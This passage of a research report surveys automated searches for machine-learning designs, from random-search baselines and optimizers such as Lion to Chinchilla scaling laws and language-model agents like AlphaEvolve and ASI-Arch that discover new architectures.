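where the two A's are average accuracies. If random cells average 97.0% and searched cells 97.5%, RI is about 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the eight methods ranged from −0.48 to 0.74. ENAS scored 0.01, which fits badly with the large gap that its inventors had found against their single random draw. Across all 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse than the random average in 13, and only one method improved on it everywhere.

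The training recipe had a much larger effect than the search. Yang and colleagues took random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them in ten ways, from plain training to a protocol with cutout, other tricks and more than twice as many passes over the data. The difference between the extremes was over 3 percentage points, while the best gain that any of the eight searches had made over the random average on CIFAR-10 was 0.69. Some of the 3 points came from extra filters in the fullest protocol rather than from training technique. With this protocol, the best of eight random architectures came within 0.25 points of the record at the time.

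Chance did so well because the architectures in the search space differed little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. A perfect search could have gained only about half a point over the average of 97.03%. When they replaced the set of operations with a deliberately poor one, accuracy dropped by just 0.18 points. Accuracy depended most on the network's outer structure, which people had designed and no search had changed.

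Differences this small are hard to measure. Retraining the same 32 architectures with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights among other things, changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average. The accuracy rankings from the two seeds had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, which means that about a quarter of all pairs swapped order. Changing the number of stacked cells had a similar effect, with some architectures moving by up to 18 places out of 32. This is a problem for methods such as DARTS, which search with 8 cells but build the final network with 20.

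These tests count most heavily against searches that used little compute, since Yang and colleagues included only methods that needed less than four GPU-days. The searches in Real and colleagues' far larger experiments beat random search, though not by much. The tests also covered only search spaces that experts had already filled with good designs. Designs in such a space are all nearly as good as each other, so a search can't improve much on them, and the tests don't show whether the search methods would have done better in a wider space.

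### Searching for learning algorithms

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) searched the widest space of all. Its candidates are whole learning algorithms, written as short programs of basic mathematical operations such as adding, multiplying and taking averages. Evolution starts with a population of empty programs, changes instructions at random, and keeps the programs that learn best on a set of small tasks. Almost all programs in this space are useless, so searching it is far harder than choosing among good cells.

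When the data came from small networks with random weights, evolution produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, although nobody had put either idea into the programs. It also built workable methods from simple parts on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. In another experiment, the researchers started from an existing algorithm and changed the conditions. When the task required protection against memorizing, programs evolved something like dropout, which ignores random parts of a network during training. When the task required fast learning, they evolved a step size that shrank over time, as it does in most training methods designed by people.

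People still supplied the operations, the tasks and the scoring. The search found ideas that researchers had known for years, so the experiment is best read as evidence that blind search can reach good learning algorithms starting from very little. It did not produce a better way to train large models.

A narrower search did produce something new. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked only for optimizers and found one they named Lion. For a weight w with current slope g, it keeps a running average m of past slopes and does the following at each step:

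c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The first line mixes the old average with the new slope. The second moves the weight by the fixed amount η (the learning rate), down if the mixture is positive and up if it is negative. It also shrinks the weight slightly, by an amount that λ controls. The third updates the average. Suppose the old average m is 0.02, the new slope is −0.10 and β₁ is 0.9. Then the mixture c is 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008. It is positive because the average outweighs the negative slope, so the weight goes down by η. The weight would go down by the same amount if c were 8.

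Adam, the usual optimizer, stores a second running average, of squared slopes, to adapt the step for each weight. Lion doesn't store this average, as *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains. That saves 4 gigabytes of memory for a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per number.

Chen and colleagues report that Lion raised the accuracy of an image model on ImageNet by up to 2% and cut the computation for one large pretraining task by up to a factor of five. For models that generate images, it cut computation by up to a factor of 2.3. For language models, Lion performed similarly to Adam or somewhat better, and in some settings the gains were small or within the noise. Lion's advantage grew with the number of training examples per step. Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

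People chose the small proxy tasks that the search ran on and simplified the program it produced. The result is three lines long, so anyone can read, check and implement it, but reading it doesn't show why it works. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) repeats the inventors' suggestion that taking the sign adds noise to the steps and that this noise helps the model on new data. The inventors proposed this explanation after the discovery, so it didn't guide the search.

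A more recent search produced a rule that is not human-readable. In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and changes in response to its rewards. The rule, which determines how the agent changes, is a neural network. It takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produces targets for the agent's next outputs. A population of agents learned by this rule in many environments at once, and gradient descent adjusted the rule to increase their rewards.

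The discovered rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. It also outperformed several leading human-designed algorithms on tests that were not used to discover it, so its advantage extended beyond the games it came from. People chose the environments, the agents' networks and the general form of the rule, and video games, like Go, are well suited to this kind of search. Still, of the discoveries described here, this is the clearest case of a machine-made learning method that outperformed the best human-designed ones even though people can't read it.

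### Searches for language models

In 2019, David So and two colleagues at Google used evolutionary search to improve the transformer. They filled the first population with copies of the transformer instead of random designs, and scored candidates on English-to-German translation. The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the translation quality of the large version of the original transformer with about 38% fewer weights.

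*Primer* (2021) describes a later search aimed at language models. Two changes produced most of its gains. One adds a depthwise convolution to the attention layers. Before attention compares positions, the convolution blends each number at a position with the corresponding number at neighbouring positions. Wider convolutions did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

The more effective change was simpler. In the feed-forward layer, the search replaced ReLU by its square:

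squared ReLU: max(0, x)²

With squared ReLU, an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3, an input of 0.5 gives 0.25, and negative inputs still give zero. In *Primer*'s experiments, it did better than SwiGLU, the gated layer that Shazeer had found by hand a year earlier. The two are closely related. If one branch of a gated layer uses ReLU and both branches have the same weights, their product is max(0, x) · x, which equals max(0, x)². So automated search and a researcher trying out formulas found nearly the same multiplication. Queiruga's explanation of gating in terms of pieces of parabola would also apply to squared ReLU.

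Model builders have mostly chosen the version that a person found. SwiGLU became standard in the model families named earlier, while squared ReLU appears in fewer, among them Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025. The pattern is similar for optimizers. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 (2024) used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and those of Kimi K2 (2025) used a version of Muon, both designed by people. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, still treats it as an open question whether a rule like Lion, discovered on small tasks, also works in full-scale training, and calls for especially careful checks across model sizes. Companies with closed models rarely publish their architectures or optimizers, so outsiders can't tell how many of today's leading systems contain a part discovered by search.

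## How far does scaling go without an explanation of why it works?

The searches described so far tried thousands of designs, mostly for small gains. Meanwhile, developers improved language models far more by making them larger and training them on more text, an idea that takes no ingenuity to propose. Scaling is also a search, but along a single dimension. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses and uses it to predict the loss of a much larger model. If the predicted loss is worth the price, the developer can train the large model without knowing why the losses lie on the curve.

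Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made this approach famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens (words and word fragments). As long as text was plentiful, each doubling of the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%, in small and large models alike. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many weights. Searching over such shapes could therefore improve the loss only slightly, while adding weights reliably lowered it.

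### The Chinchilla formula

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, so doubling the number of weights or tokens doubles the compute needed. Based on their fits, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Google DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, on just 300 billion tokens.

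Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to check this advice, and described the results with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The fit gives E, A, B, α and β. The last two terms are the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove.

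Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. They took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula. All three methods indicated that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

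The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how the learning rate was scheduled. Developers lower the learning rate during training, and a model reaches its best loss only if this decrease ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. This biased the comparison, because a short run with a schedule to match would have reached a lower loss. Most of their models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million weights, and the best split shifts slightly as models grow.

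To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points higher than Gopher. Researchers found both the mistaken rule and its correction by measurement, without needing a theory of why loss follows a power law.

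The published formula turned out to have its own error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original figures, and fitted the formula again. The published version implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, the ratio the other two methods supported. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding the data exponent to 0.28 for print made the fit even worse.

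The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. Putting in the figures for both models shows where Gopher fell short.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.132 | 0.075 |
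| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

### What each improvement costs

When model size and training data are scaled to use the least compute, halving the reducible loss means halving both of its terms. This requires 2^(1/α) times as many weights and 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, those factors are 7.7 and 11.9, which multiply to about 91 times the compute. Correcting a mistake in the fitting program changes the factors to 7.3 and 6.7, or about 49 times the compute, so the mistake had nearly doubled the estimate.

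Even the lower compute requirement rises quickly. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train and has a reducible loss of 0.157 in the corrected formula. Halving that loss would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Halving it again would take 1.4 × 10²⁷, nearly three times the estimate for Grok 4, and 62 trillion tokens. Together, the two halvings would multiply compute by about 2,400 and reduce the total loss by 6%, from 1.974 to 1.856.

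Whether that is a poor return depends on how much the lower loss improves what the model can do. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.026 in predicted loss, yet Chinchilla did much better on the exam. Loss is averaged over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, so it can fall only slightly even when a model improves a lot on the few that require knowledge or reasoning.

### What the curve leaves out

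For the same reason, the formula can't predict which abilities a larger model will have. A fall in loss might come from better arithmetic or a better memory for place names. The formula also doesn't explain why the exponents are near a third rather than a half, or predict how far the pattern continues. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from their trends but noted that loss had to level off before reaching zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different regimes can have different slopes.

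A good theory of the exponents might let researchers predict when they will change, and researchers have proposed many candidates. In most of them, the power law comes from the data. Text contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. If a model learns the common patterns first, each further stretch of training improves it a little less than the one before. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this for a simpler type of learning, kernel regression, in which more redundant data lead to a smaller exponent.

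Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted an exponent, the rate at which loss falls with more data, from the text itself. They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context reduces uncertainty about the next one. They then calculated the exponent from these measurements using a formula with no adjustable parameters. The prediction closely matched training runs on children's stories and Wikipedia text. The formula covers only the case where data are the limit, and the test models were small by current standards.

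Other researchers doubt that the data need any such structure. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found scaling laws in transformers trained to predict random walks on networks of points, where the correlations follow no power law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) attributes the exponents to general features of current language models. In this account, the model's last operation turns scores into probabilities, and the gradients that drive training shrink as predictions become confident, so this part of the loss falls as one over the cube root of training time. Wider layers reduce interference between the many concepts that share the same numbers, and extra layers average out errors. Together these give an exponent of 1/3 for size, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute, so halving the reducible loss takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute.

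That lies between the two Chinchilla estimates, and Liu and Gore's formula also fits published losses from two other model families. If they are right, most changes to architecture or data move the curve without changing its slope. But they present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification, and there is some evidence against it. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced natural language with output from simpler and simpler language models, the exponents changed steadily. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), which reports further exponents close to a third, still describes the origins of the power laws as debated. Developers began to plan very large investments around the curves six years ago, but none of these explanations is generally accepted yet.

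### Improvements that grow with scale

Researchers searching for better designs can also use scaling curves to compare them. If a new design reaches the old one's loss with a third of the compute, researchers say it has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. A small experiment correctly measures the gain at large scale if the gain is constant, but underestimates it if the gain grows with scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the largest efficiency gains in language modelling grew with scale. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the inventions responsible.

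In one set of experiments, researchers took a small modern transformer and swapped its parts for older ones, one at a time. The parts included the activation function (such as SwiGLU), the method of encoding a token's position, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. Most of the newer parts gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the step from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements evidently overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their weights for each token, raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

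They then trained families of models at different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights, and measured how fast the reducible loss fell with compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a transformer with older parts and 0.093 for a modern one. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer raised the exponent considerably. SwiGLU and the other later refinements shifted the curve but barely changed the exponent, as Liu and Gore's hypothesis would suggest.

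Because of a small difference in exponents, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. For each tenfold increase in the modern transformer's compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much to keep up, so the advantage grows about 2.4-fold. Within the measured range, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for an early transformer scaled as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. Switching to Chinchilla's proportions multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

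The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of this total, measured in logarithms so that successive factors add up. A team that had kept training at 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold in efficiency over the same decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which used an earlier version of the paper, compared the years 2017 to 2025 with a world in which compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. In that world, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain would have come from the transformer.

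An automated search that scores candidates in small runs favours changes that help small models, and may discard the ones that would help large models most. If a design with the transformer's slope had a 100-fold compute advantage at 10²² operations over one with the LSTM's slope, it would save only about 14% of the compute at 10¹⁷ operations, which a search could easily mistake for noise. At 10¹⁶ it would need twice as much compute as its rival, and the search would reject it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasoning training as a plausible real case, since it would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

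A search could guard against this by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing how quickly each improves with size, though this requires more experiments. Larger experiments also reduce the problem. As Forethought points out, even a crude transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

### How firm is this result?

The total depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight GPUs in three days, and Epoch AI objects that they extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. In their own sensitivity test, they changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so their share is more trustworthy than the total itself.

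The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years finding the right settings for transformers at each size and far less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a carefully tuned LSTM beat the machine-designed cell from Zoph and Le's earlier architecture search.

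But the paper may understate the role of scale, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts layers as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with scale.

Better data is the main rival explanation. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that newer models excel because developers fill the training text with mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Meta's older Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Alibaba's Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. Gundlach and colleagues compared losses on one fixed collection of text, so their comparison can't detect progress that comes from better data.

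Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of newer data and newer model recipes separately. They combined public recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved results as much as using 12.0 times more training compute would have, and newer recipes as much as 3.7 times more. The two gains were largely independent.

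Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small run can't show. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. Their result is still encouraging for automated search. They report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such data improvements simply by training on different selections and comparing scores.

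### Where scaling slows down

The supply of text is one limit on scaling. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web archive, and developers can't keep selecting from a fixed stock forever. Developers also use synthetic text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test how well it substitutes for human-written text. Liu and Gore are less worried because they think training steps matter more than fresh text, so developers could reuse a collection once it is large and varied enough. According to Patel and Han, leading models are already trained on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

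Electricity also limits scaling. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A run of 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, enough to halve Chinchilla's reducible loss twice, would occupy about 400,000 of these chips for 100 days and draw nearly 600 megawatts. A third halving in the same time would need about 28 gigawatts, the output of 28 large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips and longer runs would reduce the power needed, but each further halving would still take 49 times as much compute.

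Money and chip factories may run short sooner. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that growth in training compute would slow by perhaps 2029. It estimated that AI chips already took about 15% of factory capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before the industry has to build more factories. AI progress might slow two or three years after compute growth does. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would slow too, because its largest gains depended on growing compute.

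However, capabilities have not closely followed pretraining compute in recent years. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved during a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which took about the same compute to train. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's compute efficiency because they leave out the compute of any larger model that produced its training data.

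Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches a model to reason at length before it replies. The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for this training or for the extra computation used to answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though each answer costs considerably more.

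Forethought notes that nobody has published an equally clean curve for this newer dimension. There are signs that it also depends on scale. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Small models also seem to level off well below large ones. Trials on small models may therefore be a particularly poor guide to which reinforcement-learning methods would work best on the largest models.

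## What have language-model agents found when they run the search?

Most of the older searches could only choose among options people had written in advance. AutoML-Zero could build almost any program, but it changed instructions at random, so nearly all of its candidates were useless. A language model can also write any program, and because it was trained on a great deal of working code and published research, far more of its proposals run and make sense. The search still keeps only the ones that score well.

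*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs, makes edits that follow the grammar of the code and build on the logic of earlier programs and on advice from the user. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the system with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch needed millions of replies from small language models to develop 10 to 20 lines of code, and larger models didn't help. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of replies to develop up to hundreds of lines, and it does better with better language models, so one improvement could help to find the next.

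### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

To start a search, a user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The first program can be very crude. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a small image classifier:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database of earlier attempts, along with other programs that did well. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of the images correctly and another program 79.6%.
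2. It assembles a prompt with the code and scores of both programs, and asks for an improvement.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. Here it doubles the number of residual blocks (groups of layers that add their input to their output) from three to six. It also replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.
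4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, trains the new classifier and computes its score.
5. It stores the new program and its score in the database, and the next cycle begins.

The language model also gives reasons for its edits: more blocks let the network learn more complex features, and shrinking the weights discourages memorizing. Both reasons are sensible textbook advice, but if the larger network does worse, later cycles will mostly build on other programs.

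Two versions of Gemini, Google's main language model, wrote the edits. A fast one supplied many ideas and a stronger one supplied occasional better ones. The system can run easy tests first and harder ones only on the programs that pass, which makes it practical to spend about 100 hours of computation on a promising program. The method needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it can't handle problems that require experiments by hand.

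### Faster code for the same model

AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Training involves many multiplications of large matrices, and a low-level program called a kernel divides each one into pieces that a chip can handle. AlphaEvolve saved time by finding a better way to divide the work, which made the kernel 23% faster.

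The second figure is much smaller because the kernel is only one part of training. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

A search for faster kernels avoids most of the problems with proxies. The new kernel has to produce the same output as the old one, so a program can check its answers, and the search can time the real kernel instead of a small substitute. The search made Gemini slightly faster to train but not more capable, because training with the new kernel yields essentially the same model.

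Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its AI chips. Chief scientist Jeff Dean calls one of the tool's circuits counterintuitive but efficient in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later. Google requires such circuits to pass checks that they still compute the right function, so engineers can use one without finding it intuitive. The update also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improve the model's quality. It gives no newer figure for Gemini's training.

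Anthropic reports much larger gains on a task in which its Claude models speed up training code. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold with an earlier model to about 52-fold with a later one. These figures are self-reported, and the ratio depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Nobody could expect a 52-fold gain on code that specialists have already spent years making faster. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that no further gain is possible once a kernel uses a chip's full capacity. To get a more capable model, a search has to change what the network computes or how it learns.

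### New attention layers

ASI-Arch, an agent system built mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for new architectures. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to linear attention, a family of substitutes for the transformer's attention layers. Ordinary attention compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length quadruples the work. Linear attention updates a fixed-size summary at each position, so the work only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a design that corrects what its summary already holds instead of just adding to it.

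In each round, a language-model agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others for variety, and three relevant notes from a library of about 150 notes on some 100 research papers. The agent describes a new idea and writes the code for it. Automatic checks then reject ideas that are too similar to earlier ones and look for errors, such as a layer that reveals the words the model is supposed to predict. If the design passes, the system trains it, and another agent analyses the result for use in later rounds.

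The score has three equal parts:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's rating]

The function σ maps each improvement to a value between 0 and 1, so no single result can dominate. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance. This subjective rating makes up a third of the score, whereas the older searches used only measurements.

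Xu and colleagues tested designs at three sizes.

| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 beat the best existing designs |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | the best gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet |

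An earlier version of the paper counted 106 successful designs instead of 105. Exploration took about 10,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 20,000, or 830 GPU-days. Zoph and Le's search used at least 13 times as many GPU-days, though on much slower chips.

Three quarters of the candidates beat the starting design, far more than random changes to working code would be likely to produce. Xu and colleagues also found that the number of successful designs rose steadily with the number of experiments. But that number can rise steadily without steady improvement in the best design, because a design only has to pass a fixed threshold to be counted.

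In the final test, average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 51.04% for DeltaNet, 51.38% for Mamba2 (the strongest human design in the comparison) and 52.01% for the best discovered design. The discovered design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's margin of 0.34. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. The best discovered design also had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, at 15.77 compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2.

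These gains are less certain than the averages suggest. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight accuracy benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on six new ones, so part of the larger gain may have been luck that the search selected for. A single benchmark can also shift the average a lot. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than the original overall, and 0.47 points of that came from one set of yes-or-no questions.

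The discovered designs also needed more computation. Xu and colleagues trained every design on the same amount of text, but the finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet and used at least 42% more memory. In the time the finalists took to train, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text.

A search from October 2026 corrects for this by giving slower designs fewer training tokens. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After each agent has had one turn, a rule picks which goes next, favouring agents that have done well or had few turns. The team has only 80 rounds, but it tests candidates with 150 million weights instead of 20 million and then enlarges the best one to 1.3 billion. Because it runs fewer, larger experiments,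 it depends more on good proposals and less on using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

### Where the winning ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model label the source of each component in ASI-Arch's designs.

| Source | All 1,773 designs | The 105 successful designs |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Analysis of the system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
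| Original ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The successful designs drew more on the system's own experience and contained fewer original ideas than the rest. A language model guessed where each idea came from, and the agents had probably seen many relevant papers in training, so some "original" ideas may be old. The pattern is still believable, because the successful designs relied mostly on gates and convolutions and used exotic components, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, less often than the rest. All five finalists send information along several paths and use learned gates to control how much of each to keep. A gate also made SwiGLU successful.

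People had prepared the library of research notes, but a language model may be able to do this step instead. In shorter runs of 120 results, the best score was 2.55 with a library that GPT-5.5 compiled and 2.52 with the human-made one. The 0.03 difference means little, since two reruns of the same system had differed by 0.09. Human researchers had written the underlying papers in both cases.

The system also summarized patterns in its 105 successful designs as rules and applied them to other families of architectures. At 340 million weights, the selected variants improved on the GLA architecture by 2.05 points, on Mamba2 by 0.35 and on HGRN2 by 0.14. GLA is structurally close to DeltaNet, which probably explains why the rules helped it most. The rules, such as "add adaptive gates", are empirical regularities that people could also use.

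The program around the language model mattered too. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system in the style of AlphaEvolve, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-Arch's best designs lowered the training loss by 6.4%, and OpenEvolve's lowered it by 0.9%. People had built ASI-Arch's checks and chosen its library specifically for this problem, and the comparison suggests this preparation helped a lot. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that applies a similar approach to training data and learning algorithms as well as architectures.

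### From small candidates to billions of weights

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) built two search systems in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. AIRA-Compose arranges known building blocks into a complete network, and AIRA-Design writes new attention mechanisms and training scripts.

In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to test networks with millions of weights. Pepe and colleagues then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures. The AIRAformers consist of transformer components, while the AIRAhybrids also contain parts of Mamba, an architecture that updates a running summary as it processes text. At 1 billion weights, the new designs consistently outperformed Llama 3.2, a Meta design from 2024. One AIRAformer raised accuracy on a set of tasks by 2.4%, and one AIRAhybrid raised it by 3.8%.

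Pepe and colleagues also report that another AIRAformer scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2, and another AIRAhybrid 23% faster than Nvidia's Nemotron-2. This may matter more than the accuracy gains, because if the new designs have steeper scaling curves, their advantage would grow with compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. But even the largest size, 3 billion weights, is only about a hundredth of Gopher's 280 billion, so the curves would have to hold far beyond the sizes tested.

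Agents were less successful at inventing new mechanisms. The 20 agents in AIRA-Design wrote attention layers for Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs. They came within 2.3% of the best human result on matching documents and 2.6% on classifying text, but didn't beat either. The agents in these experiments did better when they recombined known parts, much as ASI-Arch did with gates and convolutions.

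### Language models and classical search together

A language model can do part of the search and leave the rest to another algorithm. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) used a language model to design a good network and then turn it into a search space. The model divides its network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which allows about 10¹⁸ combinations. Regularized evolution (Real and colleagues, 2018) then searches for the combination that works best.

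The combined system, AgentNAS, beat the published results on 11 of 17 varied tasks, although most of its results come from a single run. The language model's first design already beat them on 10. On classifying images projected onto a sphere, that design had an error of 45.1%, which evolution reduced to 38.7%. On two tasks, evolution made the result slightly worse. In further tests, the language model's proposals improved quickly but soon levelled off, while evolution kept finding gains. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this is because each proposal is close to an independent guess, whereas evolution systematically tests how several choices work together.

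Seven of the tasks make it somewhat less likely that the model succeeded just by recalling a good published network for each dataset. Jeong and colleagues hid the subject of these tasks and told the model only basic facts such as the shape of the inputs and outputs. The model could inspect the data but worked out the subject only once, when the data were chess positions. Its final networks still had an average error of 13.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best of six older search methods on each task.

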